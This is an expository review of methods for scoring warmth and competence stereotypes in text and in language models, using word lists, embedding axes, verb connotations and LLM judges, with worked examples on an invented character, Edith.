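WordNet can link words that give quite different impressions. In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) gives the example of "skinny" and "slender" and argues that people should rate each word directly. He started from an existing list of about 44,000 words and dropped most of the emotionally neutral ones, which left just over 26,000. Hundreds of English speakers, about 69% of them in the United States, rated the words separately for trust, which corresponds to morality, and for sociability. The scale ran from −3 (very untrustworthy or unsociable) to 3 (very trustworthy or sociable). Each word received about eight ratings for sociability and 11 for trust, and its score for each is the average rating.

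Mohammad checked the reliability of the scores by repeatedly splitting each word's ratings into two random halves and correlating the scores from the two halves. The correlations were above .94, so another set of similar raters would probably produce almost the same scores.

A word's warmth score is its sociability score or its trust score, whichever is farther from zero. "Birdbrain" has −1.71 for sociability and −2.62 for trust, so its warmth is −2.62. The rule reflects the idea that someone can seem warm by being either kind or honest, but it hides differences between the two scores. "Epidemiologist" has 2.36 for trust and −0.71 for sociability, so it counts as warm. Mohammad recommends using the separate scores when the two are likely to differ, as with politicians who seem sociable but untrustworthy.

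The competence scores come from an earlier list, in which people rated words for dominance. Dominance is closer to assertiveness than to ability.

For a body of text, Mohammad subtracts the percentage of low words from the percentage of high words. This equals prevalence multiplied by direction, so texts that differ in both can get the same score. If 10% of the words concern warmth and all are high, the score is .10. If 30% concern warmth, with 20% high and 10% low, the score is also .10, although warmth is much more prevalent in the second text and its direction is less consistent.

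Mohammad applied this measure to American and Canadian posts on Twitter (now X) from 2015 to 2021. Posts that mentioned "elderly" scored high on warmth and low on competence, which matches where the SCM places elderly people. "High" here means above the average post, which scored about .50 on warmth. But the words around a group's name do not always describe the group. Posts about doctors scored lower on competence than posts about nurses, and Mohammad suggests that many of the posts about doctors were about people who could not get to see one.

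Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) note in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* that the list now has over 42,000 words and phrases, but that even a large list captures little of how a sentence changes the meaning of its words.

### From word embeddings to a warmth axis

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. A program computes it from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. If each list is treated as an arrow, the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way.

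Nicolas and colleagues used embeddings to check whether the words within each dictionary belong together. Pairs of words from the same dictionary had an average similarity of .177, compared with .097 for pairs from different dictionaries. They also averaged the word vectors in each dictionary, and the averages for warmth and competence had a similarity of .896. These averages mostly reflect the fact that both dictionaries contain words for describing people, so their similarity does not mean that warmth and competence are nearly the same thing.

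To measure warmth, one therefore has to remove what warm and cold words have in common. Subtraction does this:

warmth axis = (average of the high-warmth words) − (average of the low-warmth words)

The score of a word is its projection on the axis, or how far it reaches in the axis's direction:

score = (word · axis) ÷ (length of the axis)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A positive score means the word is closer to the warm end, and a negative score means it is closer to the cold end. The same method works for competence or beliefs with different seed words.

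Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) first applied this idea to the SCM in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, using the seed words of Nicolas and colleagues. They calculated a word's warmth and competence together by finding the combination of the two axes that comes closest to the word's embedding. This allows for overlap between the axes, which is likely because each seed word has a label for only one dimension, as Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022) explain in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*. For example, "friendly" has a label for warmth but not for competence.

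The 2021 test used 3,159 non-seed words from the expanded dictionaries. The best of five sets of embeddings put 85.0% of the warmth words and 85.8% of the competence words on the correct side of zero. The worst results were 72.8% for warmth and 72.6% for competence. Always guessing the more common direction would score above 50%, because about 70% of the warmth words in the full expanded dictionaries are low and about 64% of the competence words are high. The test also measures agreement with WordNet's links, not directly with human judgment.

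Fraser and colleagues then averaged the embeddings of words that crowdworkers had given as stereotypes of 24 groups. About two-thirds of the groups fell in the quadrant that earlier surveys predicted, compared with a quarter expected by chance. Among the misses were Arabs, whom surveys had placed with the groups seen as cold and incompetent. Words such as "dangerous" and "violent" moved them to the cold and competent quadrant, probably because they imply the ability to carry out a threat. "Gentleman" came out warmer than the surveys had found for men in general, because people described gentlemen as polite and considerate.

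In 2024, Fraser and colleagues tested dictionary counts and axes on the same adjectives, comparing both methods with people's ratings of the ten occupations. They put each adjective into a short sentence before computing its embedding. The axes matched the ratings better on most dimensions, but not on assertiveness, where their correlation was only .53. Raters considered farmers the least assertive of the ten, perhaps because they took the word to mean pushy. But people also called farmers hard-working and strong, words that the axis scored as assertive.

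### Embeddings that depend on context

The 2021 embeddings give each word one list of numbers, whatever the sentence. Language models compute a new list, called a contextual embedding, for each occurrence of a word, so "warm" gets different numbers in "a warm welcome" and "a warm bath". Researchers can use contextual embeddings to study what a model associates with a word, but they have to choose the sentences.

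Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, generated up to five example sentences for each seed word and averaged the word's embeddings across them. They used these averages to represent the high and low words for each axis. They did this for twelve models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3, all much smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026. Besides warmth and competence, they built axes for seven narrower dimensions, including politics and religion.

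OLMo did best overall at sorting further dictionary words into high and low, scoring 83% for warmth and 84% for competence. Llama-3-8B scored 79% and 81%. The older, context-free embeddings had done slightly better.

Gemma-2B and GPT-2 both scored 66% for warmth and 67% for competence, exactly what a program would score by calling every word cold and competent. GPT-Neo scored 66% and 33%, the result of calling every word cold and incompetent. The likely reason is that zero is not the midpoint of these models' scores. With the average score as the cut-off instead, GPT-Neo rose to 76% and 71%. Gemma-2B's 96% for religion is also no better than calling every word high, since 142 of the 148 test words were high.

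A shifted midpoint matters less when comparing two groups, since it affects both. Schuster and colleagues compared 100 common female names with 100 common male names in neutral sentences such as "This is Mary". Female names were closer than male names to the warm end in all twelve models. Male names were closer to the competent end in most models, but OLMo showed no reliable difference and GPT-Neo showed the reverse. On the narrower politics axis, male names were closer to the traditional end in six models.

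Results for nine pairs of words such as "woman" and "man" were in the same direction but often not significant. In the newer models, words for transgender and nonbinary people scored as less warm than the averages for the male and female words, though there were too few terms for a proper statistical test. These results are associations inside the models and do not show that a model would write a warmer story about Mary than about James.

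### Scoring one description by both methods

The following invented description of Edith has eight adjectives:

> Edith is warm, friendly and honest, with a twinkly smile. She is forgetful, and stubborn about her roses. She is a religious woman with traditional tastes.

For the dictionary scores, suppose that "twinkly" is not on any list. The other seven adjectives are in the dictionaries or their seed lists.

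The embedding scores below are invented for illustration. To calculate such a score in a simple case, suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers. If the high-warmth words average (0.4, 0.3) and the low-warmth words average (−0.2, −0.5), the warmth axis is the difference, (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. If "twinkly" is (0.4, 0.2), its warmth score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

| Adjective | Dictionary entry | Warmth axis | Competence axis | Beliefs axis |
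|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | sociability, high | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| friendly | sociability, high | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| honest | morality, high | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| twinkly | none | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| forgetful | ability, low | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| stubborn | assertiveness, high | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| religious | religion, high | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| traditional | politics, high | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
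| Average | | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Three of the eight adjectives are on the warmth lists, all as high-warmth words, so the prevalence of warmth is 3 ÷ 8 = .38 and its direction is 1. Competence has a prevalence of 2 ÷ 8 = .25 and a direction of 0, because "forgetful" and "stubborn" have opposite directions. Beliefs have a prevalence of .25 and a direction of 1, towards the traditional end.

The competence score of zero is misleading because Edith is low on ability and high on assertiveness rather than average on both, so it is better to report the facets separately. The axis gives a slightly negative average because it scores "forgetful" much further toward incompetence than it scores "stubborn" toward competence. It also gives "twinkly" some warmth, which the dictionary could not do.

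However, the average on an axis combines prevalence and direction. Edith's warmth is 0.30 rather than 0.6 mainly because adjectives about other things lower the average. An analyst can estimate prevalence separately with a rule from the 2024 comparison by Fraser and colleagues, who counted a text as relevant to a dimension if its score was at least 0.5 in either direction. Here, three adjectives are relevant to warmth, one to competence and two to beliefs.

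### Negation, missing words, several senses and drift

Suppose the description also says that Edith is "not lazy or helpless". Both adjectives are low-assertiveness words, and a program that only counts words ignores the "not". Her direction for competence falls from 0 to −.5, although the new phrase defends her. Averaging the embeddings of single words has the same flaw. Comparisons between groups may still be valid if writers negate words equally often for every group, but not if they keep denying a stereotype about one group, for example by insisting that old women are not helpless. Sarcasm causes a similar problem, as in a tweet that Fraser and colleagues collected in 2022, which called accountants "super fun haha".

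Words outside the list are a problem mainly for dictionaries, which ignore them. An embedding can score almost any word in its training data, including words that have nothing to do with anyone's character. Rated lists can have the same problem. In Mohammad's list, "wedding" has a warmth of 2.88 and "sundeck" 1.88, and both would count as high under the cut-off of 1.5 that he uses in his study of children's vocabulary. A story about a cold guest at a wedding could therefore score as warmer because of its setting. Counting only words that describe the character avoids much of this.

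Words with several senses can cause errors with both dictionaries and embeddings. Nicolas and colleagues chose senses carefully when they built their dictionaries, but a program that matches spellings cannot distinguish the senses in a text. Their morality dictionary includes "setup", meaning a trick to incriminate someone, so the program could count a story about a computer setup as mentioning dishonesty. An embedding with one list of numbers per word blends the senses. A contextual embedding can separate them if the surrounding sentence makes the sense clear, but the results depend on the model and the example sentences. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, BERT did markedly worse without example sentences, and GPT-2 did much worse with sentences from Reddit than with sentences from other sources.

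Finally, the associations of words change. Mohammad points out that English speakers associate interracial relationships with coldness and immorality much less than they did a century ago, but the entries in a word list stay the same until someone updates them. Embeddings also reflect the period of their training text. Someone comparing a model's imitation of a Victorian novel with its modern stories might therefore mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in stereotypes.

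Embeddings also reflect the prejudices of their training text, so a word for an ethnic group may have a warmth score that doesn't depend on how the group is described. Fraser and colleagues therefore removed words such as "black" and "white" from the descriptions before scoring them. When the aim is to measure how a text portrays a group, the group's name should not contribute to the score.

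## Scoring sentences and characters

A dictionary or a warmth axis scores "hopeless" the same way whether the word describes Edith, her nephew or the weather. To score a character, an analyst also has to know whom a description concerns, who gives it and whether that person means it. Here is another invented passage from Edith's story:

> "She's hopeless with money," said her nephew. Edith was not hopeless. She had kept the books of a shipping firm for thirty years, and that morning she had found two mistakes in his sums. Then she poured her tea into the sugar bowl. "Brilliant," she muttered.

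Suppose a dictionary lists "hopeless" as low on competence and "brilliant" as high. A program that only counts words finds two low words and one high word in the text about Edith, so her direction score is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −.33, although most readers would conclude that she is good with money.

| Description | Who gives it | What a word count records | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hopeless with money" | Nephew | Low competence | An opinion that the next sentences contradict |
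| "not hopeless" | Narrator | Low competence | A defence of Edith |
| Thirty years of bookkeeping, two mistakes found | Narrator | Nothing | High competence |
| "Brilliant" | Edith, about herself | High competence | Sarcasm about a small blunder |

### Finding the person and the speaker

A story may call the same character "Edith", "she" and "my aunt". Programs make mistakes when grouping these expressions, a task called coreference resolution. In *LLM_annotate*, Rosenbusch (2026) used *Pride and Prejudice* to test a tool for analyzing fictional characters. The tool proposed merging "Miss Bennet" with "Jane Bennet", although the novel has several Miss Bennets. A manual check found that all three actions listed under "Miss Bennet" were Jane's, but the list could easily have included an action by one of her sisters.

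A sentence's grammar can also cause a program to score a group incorrectly. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) describes a sentence in which "homosexual" modified "relationships", the subject of the verb "violate". The program scored gay people as if they had violated something.

Some studies avoid the problem by scoring whole stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda et al., 2026) counted words across all the characters in generated bedtime stories, so its counts describe the language of a story and not the portrayal of its hero. It also dropped negated words instead of counting them as their opposites. In Edith's passage, this rule would remove one "hopeless" and raise her score from −.33 to 0.

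Dropping a negated word is safer than reversing its score, because "not hopeless" is weaker praise than "capable". A denial can also convey the stereotype it rejects. The narrator has a reason to deny that Edith is hopeless only if readers might expect her to be. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, draw on a theory in which negation and irony can both do this. But they left both out of their checklist because they wanted features that a rater could identify with as little interpretation as possible.

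Their checklist covers whether a sentence names a social group, whether it concerns one member or the whole group, and whether it describes a single situation or a lasting characteristic. "Women can't drive in the rain" concerns a whole group and a lasting characteristic, so it conveys a stereotype directly. Every sentence about Edith concerns only one person.

An analyst also has to separate the narrator's view from the characters' views. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) did this for single verbs. If a writer reports that one person "violated" another, the verb suggests that the writer sympathises with the victim, and separately that the victim dislikes the offender. In Edith's passage, the nephew rates her competence low and the narrator rates it high, so an average would misrepresent both views. A study of what stories endorse should use the narrator's view, while a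 study of how often characters call old women hopeless should use the nephew's.

### A dataset of rated sentences

In January 2026, Ayesh and colleagues published a sentence-level dataset that handles attribution by naming a target for every sentence. It contains 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a target. About nine in ten posts come from a 2016 collection of opinions on politicians and controversial topics, and the rest come from a larger corpus of online text. The targets are Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Barack Obama, women, religious people, nonreligious people and environmentalists. The three politicians account for 70% of the pairs.

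For each pair and dimension, between four and seven fluent English speakers rated how much trust, sociability or competence the post's author seemed to express towards the target, from −3 to 3, with 0 for neutral or not expressed. They were told to set aside their own opinions and ignore what the post implied about anyone else.

The examples in the guidelines show that scoring still requires a lot of interpretation. For one that accuses Clinton of hiding her emails and lying, the guidelines suggest −3 for trust and +2 for competence, because concealment takes planning. Competence here includes power, control and assertiveness, so it is closer to agency in the ABC model than to ability. For another, in which a man praises his wife, the guidelines suggest the highest ratings for women as a group. By that rule, a fond description of Edith would count as a statement about old women in general.

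In a third example, someone posting asks religious people to leave a meeting so that the "grown ups" can continue. The suggested sociability rating is −3, although the post does not describe religious people as unfriendly. The writer wants to exclude them, which in the attitude triad is behaviour towards a group rather than a belief about its traits.

The table shows how closely the raters agreed and how well computer models predicted their average ratings. Split-half reliability is the correlation between the average ratings from two random halves of the raters. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between individual raters and ranges from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

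| Measure | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | .76 | .68 | .56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .60 | .50 | .30 |
| Best model, exact match on seven levels | 43% | 46% | 36% |
| Always guessing the commonest of seven levels | 22% | 26% | 24% |
| Best model, match on low, neutral or high | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Share of pairs in the commonest of the three classes | 58% | 62% | 47% |

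Competence was the hardest dimension for both people and models to score. Part of the models' error must come from the labels, because different raters would have produced somewhat different averages. People also agreed less about groups, which matter most to analysts of stereotypes, than about politicians. Alpha was at most .41 for each of the four groups on every dimension.

No model was best on every measure. GPT-4o was most accurate on trust, but BERTweet, a much smaller model trained on part of the dataset, was most accurate on competence and seven-level sociability. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test but now several releases old, came first only on three-level sociability. GPT-4o's ratings fell within one point of the human average for 91% of pairs on trust and 80% on competence.

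Adding rated examples to the prompt often made the language models less accurate. They defaulted to neutral ratings more often and took sarcasm literally. Görge and colleagues found that examples helped, but many of their questions were about the form of a sentence, which is easier to teach by example than an overall impression.

The dataset is also limited because most of its posts simply approve or disapprove of someone. Trust and sociability correlated at .79, and each correlated with competence at nearly .70, although largely different people rated the three dimensions. Only 159 pairs, about a tenth, averaged positive on one dimension and negative on another. A model could therefore do quite well on the dataset by detecting approval alone and still fail on a portrait as mixed as Edith's.

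### Rating film protagonists action by action

A film script gives a rater far more evidence than a post, because the protagonist may act hundreds of times. In *What makes for an enjoyable protagonist?*, Rosenbusch (2026) asked whether audiences prefer warm and competent leads, and used the language model gpt-4.1-mini to rate the protagonists of 2,858 films and series.

He used the tool he had tried on *Pride and Prejudice*. It splits a script into short sections and prompts the model to list what a character does, says or conspicuously fails to do in each. The model then rates every item on a six-point scale, using the researcher's definition and examples. For warmth, organising a get-together was a positive example and boasting a negative one. For competence, the examples included winning something and failing to understand something. Each character's warmth score is the average of about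 183 ratings, and the competence score is the average of about 228.

Warmth and competence correlated at .289 across protagonists, so they shared only about 8% of their variation. That is much less than in the social media posts, probably because a script shows many separate acts while a post tends to express one overall judgment. The same model rated both traits, so if it tended to favour some characters on both, the true correlation could be even weaker.

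Audiences slightly preferred warmer and more competent protagonists. Films whose protagonist was one standard deviation above average in warmth were rated 0.042 points higher on IMDb's ten-point scale, and the difference for competence was 0.055 points. These associations did not differ meaningfully between genres. Male protagonists were slightly less warm than female ones and about equally competent. Films with male leads were rated 0.34 points higher, which Rosenbusch thinks partly reflects the smaller budgets of films led by women.

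These averages leave out how a character changes. A miser who becomes generous in the last scene scores as fairly cold. The model also rated each section without information about the ending, whereas a person who has seen the whole film can reinterpret an early act. Rosenbusch gives the example of Severus Snape in the *Harry Potter* books, whose early behaviour only seems evil.

### What a check on 100 ratings establishes

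To check the model, Rosenbusch compared 100 of its ratings, chosen at random, with human ratings of the same items. The correlation was .83. With a sample of that size, the correlation for all the ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about .76 to .88. At either end of that range, the model ranked single actions much as a person would, which is good evidence that it applied the definitions correctly.

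Rosenbusch infers that a character's average over more than 100 ratings must be very close to the average a person would give. This holds if the model's errors are random, but averaging does not remove a consistent error. If the model rated the same act as slightly warmer when a woman performed it, every woman's average would be too high. A correlation also ignores any constant difference, so it would still be .83 if the model's ratings were all a point too high.

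The difference in warmth between male and female protagonists was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the rating scale. Women were 23% of the protagonists in the gender analysis, so a check of 100 randomly sampled ratings would include about 23 of women's actions, far too few to rule out a bias of 0.07 points. The difference may be real, but the check cannot show whether it comes from how the screenwriters portrayed women or from bias in the model's ratings.

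The check also starts from the actions that the model listed, so it cannot detect any that the model missed. In the test on *Pride and Prejudice*, the tool produced 1,981 annotations when it split the novel into short sections and only 578 when it worked chapter by chapter. Human reviewers found the two sets about equally accurate. Both sets also supported the conclusion that characters who favour social hierarchy are less agreeable, with correlations of −.74 and −.82 across ten characters. Missing two-thirds of the actions did not change the conclusion in this test, but it could if the model overlooked some kinds of characters more than others.

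### Reading power from verbs

Another way to score a character is by grammar, according to whether the character acts or is acted upon. Linguists call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the theme. In the street party scene from Edith's story, neighbours move her chair, bring her cake and plan next year's party without her, so she is the theme of several verbs and the agent of none.

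The method grew out of work by Rashkin and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers what each of about 1,000 common verbs implies about the people involved. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) added two judgments. Power is whether a verb implies that the agent has authority over the theme or the reverse. Agency is whether it presents the agent as decisive and able to drive the story. Someone who "implores" a court has less power than the court, and someone who "waits" has little agency.

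Suppose Edith implores her nephew to return her chequebook, and he does. The verb "implores" gives her a power score of −1. If the writer changes it to "demands", the score becomes +1, even though he returns the chequebook either way. Scoring the verb therefore captures a choice by the writer that a list of traits would miss.

Three people rated each verb, and they seldom matched exactly. Agreement (alpha) was .34 for power and .27 for agency. Most disagreements were between a neutral label and a definite one, and opposite labels were rare. The raters saw placeholders instead of characters, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender could not influence them. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) instead showed raters sentences from newspapers, such as one about a firefighter rescuing a boy. Full sentences clarify what a verb means,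 but raters may then judge the firefighter rather than the verb.

Sap and colleagues applied the lists to about 21,000 characters in 772 film scripts. Scripts mark narration and dialogue, so the researchers could score them separately. In the narration, the odds that a character was a woman fell by about 61% with each standard-deviation rise in high-agency verbs, controlling for how much the character spoke. In the dialogue, men also used more high-agency verbs, and women used more low-agency ones.

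Verb scores need a comparison like this one because almost any character who does things will score high. About 78% of the rated verbs implied high agency, and 73% gave the agent more power. A character who does nothing, like Edith at the party, gets no agency score, so an analyst should also report how often each character is an agent.

Power and agency in this sense overlap with the dimensions of the SCM and the ABC model but are not the same, and neither measures warmth. Agency in verbs is closest to the assertiveness facet of competence. It does not measure ability, since a character can act decisively and still fail. Power in verbs is a relation between two characters in one event, while power in the ABC model is a group's standing in society. A rich man who begs his doctor for help has little power in the verb sense but high standing in society. Power and agency can also differ within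 one sentence. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) gives the example "She amuses him", where she has high agency but he has more power.

The software in *Riveter* (2023) automates the procedure. It groups the names and pronouns for each character, extracts each agent, verb and theme, looks up the verb and averages the scores. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) used it to compare how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe 158 wars. Some editions gave their own side more power and agency than the enemy, and others gave it less. Xia and Gomez-Zara changed the software to link each score to its sentence, so that anyone could look up the wording behind a result. They also had native speakers check 50 extracted triples in each of four languages.

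### When a language model judges generated text

Verb lists give "implores" the same score for every character. A language model scores the whole sentence, including the character's age and gender, and may rate the same act differently for different people. If another language model wrote the text, the two may have learned the same associations from similar training data. The measurement is then partly circular, because the scoring model shares the bias it is supposed to detect.

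A judge's own stereotypes can distort its ratings in either direction. A judge that associates old age with forgetfulness might rate "Edith checked the sums again" as a sign of confusion and the same sentence about a man of forty as a sign of care. It would then report a stereotype that the writer had not put there. A judge that treats helplessness as normal in old ladies might give a helpless old lady a neutral rating and miss the stereotype. Görge and colleagues warn that models which detect stereotypes may reflect the biases in their own training data.

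The film scripts avoid half of this problem because people wrote them, but the half that concerns the judge remains. A model may also have been trained on other text about a famous character, so its rating of James Bond may reflect his reputation as well as his lines. Rosenbusch's tool accepts a book's title as extra context and treats such background knowledge as an advantage, but that knowledge is a source of error when measuring what one text attributes to a character.

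The usual safeguard is to have people rate a sample of the same texts. More than one person should rate them, because a model's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless we know how well people agree with each other. Even recent models can fail this check. Muthukumarana and colleagues found that their model judge agreed only weakly with human raters of children's stories.

Rosenbusch also recommends repeating an analysis with other models and settings. If the results change, they depended on the model or settings. Consistent results are weaker evidence than agreement with people, because different models learn from much of the same text.

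To limit the judge model's discretion, Görge and colleagues prompt it to identify specific features of a sentence, then combine its answers using a fixed formula whose weights come from human rankings of stereotypes. A reader can check each answer and see how it affected the score. The models identified the words for a group well but sometimes made mistakes with the behaviour and characteristics attributed to it, which is where an analyst most needs help.

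A more direct test is to change only the character's age or gender in the text. If a judge rates Edith as less competent at eighty-one than at forty-one for identical actions, the difference comes from the judge. Human readers might also rate her lower at eighty-one. A model that reproduced their ratings could then help predict what impression a story makes, but its ratings would not show how much of that impression the writer put into the text.

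## Traits that language models assign when asked about groups

Besides scoring text, a researcher can give the model the psychologists' questionnaire, for example by asking how warm American society considers elderly people on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the answers to the warmth items and to the competence items gives the group a position on the SCM map, which can be compared with its position in surveys of people. A model that rates elderly people high on warmth and near the middle on competence, as people did in 2002, has reproduced their public image. These ratings do not establish whether the model will also write Edith as sweet and slightly helpless.

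*StereoMap*, an early study published as a conference paper in 2023, asked language models how society views various demographic groups and placed the answers on the warmth and competence map. Ostrow and Lopez (2025) used both questionnaires and generated stories in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*. They report that the *StereoMap* ratings correlated with the 2002 survey.

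When *StereoMap* prompted the models for reasons, their answers often cited statistics and research about social inequality. A rating that matches human ratings can therefore come from text that studies prejudice as well as from text that expresses it. The 2002 results had also been in print for two decades, so they may have been in the models' training data. The same problem affects the models that have replaced those of 2023.

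### The sixteen trait pairs and two early models

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, had already made a similar comparison with the 16 trait pairs that Koch's team selected for the ABC model. They paid 247 people to rate groups "as viewed by American society", using sliders from 0 to 100 between opposing traits such as powerless and powerful. As checks, participants had to name the group they had just rated, recall which traits they had marked high and low, and rate one group twice. The 133 who passed provided 20 usable sets of ratings for each of 25 groups. A few participants said they felt unqualified to speak for others, which is a difficulty with any question about society's view.

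The models were BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word and cannot answer a questionnaire. Cao and colleagues instead measured how strongly each model linked a group to a trait word. One measure compares the word's probability after the group's name with its probability when the group is blank too:

score = log (probability of "powerful" in "Elderly people are …" ÷ probability of "powerful" in "… are …")

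If the two probabilities for "powerful" are .004 and .008, its score is log(.004/.008), or −0.69. If those for "powerless" are .006 and .003, its score is 0.69. Subtracting the second score from the first gives −1.39, which places elderly people towards the powerless end. Without the division, common words would seem to describe every group.

"Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models" (Cao et al., 2022) also proposed the sensitivity test, which measures how much the weights in a model's last layer would have to change to make a trait its first choice for the blank in a sentence about a group. A smaller change indicates a stronger association. The idea is that two traits can be equally improbable while one needs a much smaller change to become the first choice, because the model has seen many sentences about men, say, and few about blind people.

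The researchers compared the models with people using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. They first tried many sentence patterns on four groups with five ratings each, and kept those that matched people best.

| Measure | RoBERTa, pilot | RoBERTa, all 25 groups | BERT, pilot | BERT, all 25 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
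| Word probability | .280 | .169 | .215 | .094 |
| Word probability, corrected for words the model splits into pieces | .258 | .175 | .123 | .015 |
| Sensitivity test | .253 | .199 | .214 | .116 |

At the best correlation, .199, the model and the participants agreed on the order of about 60% of pairs. Cao and colleagues call this correlation moderate, but it is at the very bottom of the range they cite for that label. Every correlation was lower in the full comparison than in the pilot, as one would expect after picking the best of many patterns on a small sample. The researchers also checked the three traits that a model linked most strongly to a group at each end of the scales. For RoBERTa, 65% of these traits were on the side that people had chosen, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

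Because any group name fits the same sentence pattern, the researchers could also test combinations such as "Asian teenager". RoBERTa's scores for a combination tended to resemble its scores for one of the parts, with an average correlation of .56 with the closer part. Age and politics tended to affect the scores more than the identity they were paired with, while race and nationality tended to affect them less. In a model like this, the word "elderly" would probably affect how Edith is portrayed more than her nationality would.

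### Words that the models supply

A test that uses a list of 16 trait pairs can detect only the stereotypes on that list. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore let a model supply the words, and it used personal names instead of group labels. The study took 50 short social situations from a multiple-choice quiz, each followed by a question about how one would describe the person. RoBERTa changed up to three words of the correct answer to produce wrong answers. A version of BERT trained on the quiz then chose between the correct answer and two wrong ones, while the researchers swapped in 220 names typical of Black, white, Asian and Hispanic men and women.

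The model associated "violent" more with Black women than with white women if a wrong answer containing the word misled it more often when the character had a Black woman's name. The score is the difference between the rates at which the word misled the model with each set of names, divided by their average. "Innocent" scored .060 and "violent" .039 towards Black women's names, while "outgoing" scored .040 and "funny" .035 towards white women's. These gaps are small, since a word that misled the model 51.5% of the time with one set of names and 48.5% with the other would score .060.

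The analysis covered 443 words, so about 22 could be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. "Innocent", "violent" and "funny" would remain significant after correcting for this, but "outgoing" would not.

An and colleagues mapped such words onto the traits of the ABC model by hand, which takes judgment. The language model linked both "innocent" and "violent" to Black women's names, but the two words are opposites on communion, and "cousin", another word on that list, fits none of the 16 trait pairs. The BERT model answered only 60.5% of the original quiz questions correctly, and it too has long been superseded.

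Later chatbots can list traits directly, and Nicolas and Caliskan asked them for 50 single words that most Americans would think describe a group. They named the groups with 1,366 terms covering 87 categories, such as "millionaire" for rich people. When they clustered the answers by the similarity of their embeddings, the clusters largely matched the existing stereotype content dictionaries. They then used the dictionaries to count the answers under 14 dimensions, which include health, appearance, emotions and deviance as well as the facets of warmth and competence.

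| | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers covered by the full taxonomy | 93.5% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Answers covered by warmth and competence alone | about 54% | about 54% | 63% |

Warmth and competence were the most common topics, but a questionnaire limited to those two dimensions would have missed 37% of what Llama 3 listed and about 46% of what the other two models listed. For example, ChatGPT's list for poor people contained many words about emotions. The larger taxonomy's dimensions also helped explain each model's general evaluations of the groups. The positivity of the listed words explained 24% of the variation in ChatGPT's evaluations, and adding the dimensions raised this to 53%. The gain was much smaller for Llama 3, from 29% to 34%.

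Open lists also show how often a dimension comes up, which rating scales cannot. ChatGPT's words for women concerned sociability more often than its words for men, although the direction (high or low sociability) was similar for both. Sociability accounted for 7.8% of first answers and 17.5% of fiftieth answers, so a researcher who asks for five words will find a smaller share about warmth than one who asks for fifty. People show the same pattern when they describe groups in their own words.

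### Six models rate the regions of China

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) applied the SCM to 34 provinces and other top-level regions of China. The researchers tested three Chinese and three American models, all from 2026. Each model rated its "default impression" of a region's residents from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, including friendliness and trustworthiness, and four competence traits, including intelligence and ambition. Each prompt covered one region and one trait, and the researchers repeated it five times.

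The ratings differed considerably between regions. In some models, the highest and lowest regions were three points apart on ambition, out of a possible four. Models agreed more about competence (an average correlation of .88 between pairs of models) than about warmth (.76). The joint study by the SCM and ABC researchers found that people also disagree more about warmth. However, models trained on similar text are not independent raters in the way people are.

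Competence ratings had an average correlation of .81 with the size of a region's economy across the 31 mainland regions. The correlation with income per person was lower, at .68. These correlations resemble the link between status and competence in human surveys. Warmth ratings had a weaker, negative correlation with the size of the economy (−.33).

In all six models, regions rated warmer tended to be rated less competent. The correlations ranged from −.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −.16 in GPT-5.4, and all but the last were significant. Di and colleagues call this a human-like mixed structure. The SCM describes this pattern, but when people rate whole societies, warmth and competence usually correlate positively.

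The choice of groups could account for much of the difference. Surveys of a whole society include homeless people, whom raters place low on both dimensions, and the raters' own groups, which they often place high on both. These groups raise the correlation between the two dimensions, and a list of provinces has no obvious equivalents. A closer comparison is the ratings of EU countries, where no country was rated high on both scales or low on both. Each prompt mentioned only one region, so the trade-off cannot come from comparing two side by side. Testing whether the models exaggerate the trade-off would require Chinese respondents to rate the same 34 regions on the same traits.

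### Positive answers, missing answers and wording

Chatbots tend to describe groups more positively than people do. The table gives the direction scores that Nicolas and Caliskan calculated from the lists of traits, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. The human figures come from earlier surveys in which people described groups in their own words.

| Dimension | People | ChatGPT 3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3, base model |
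|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | −.09 | .30 | .45 | −.14 |
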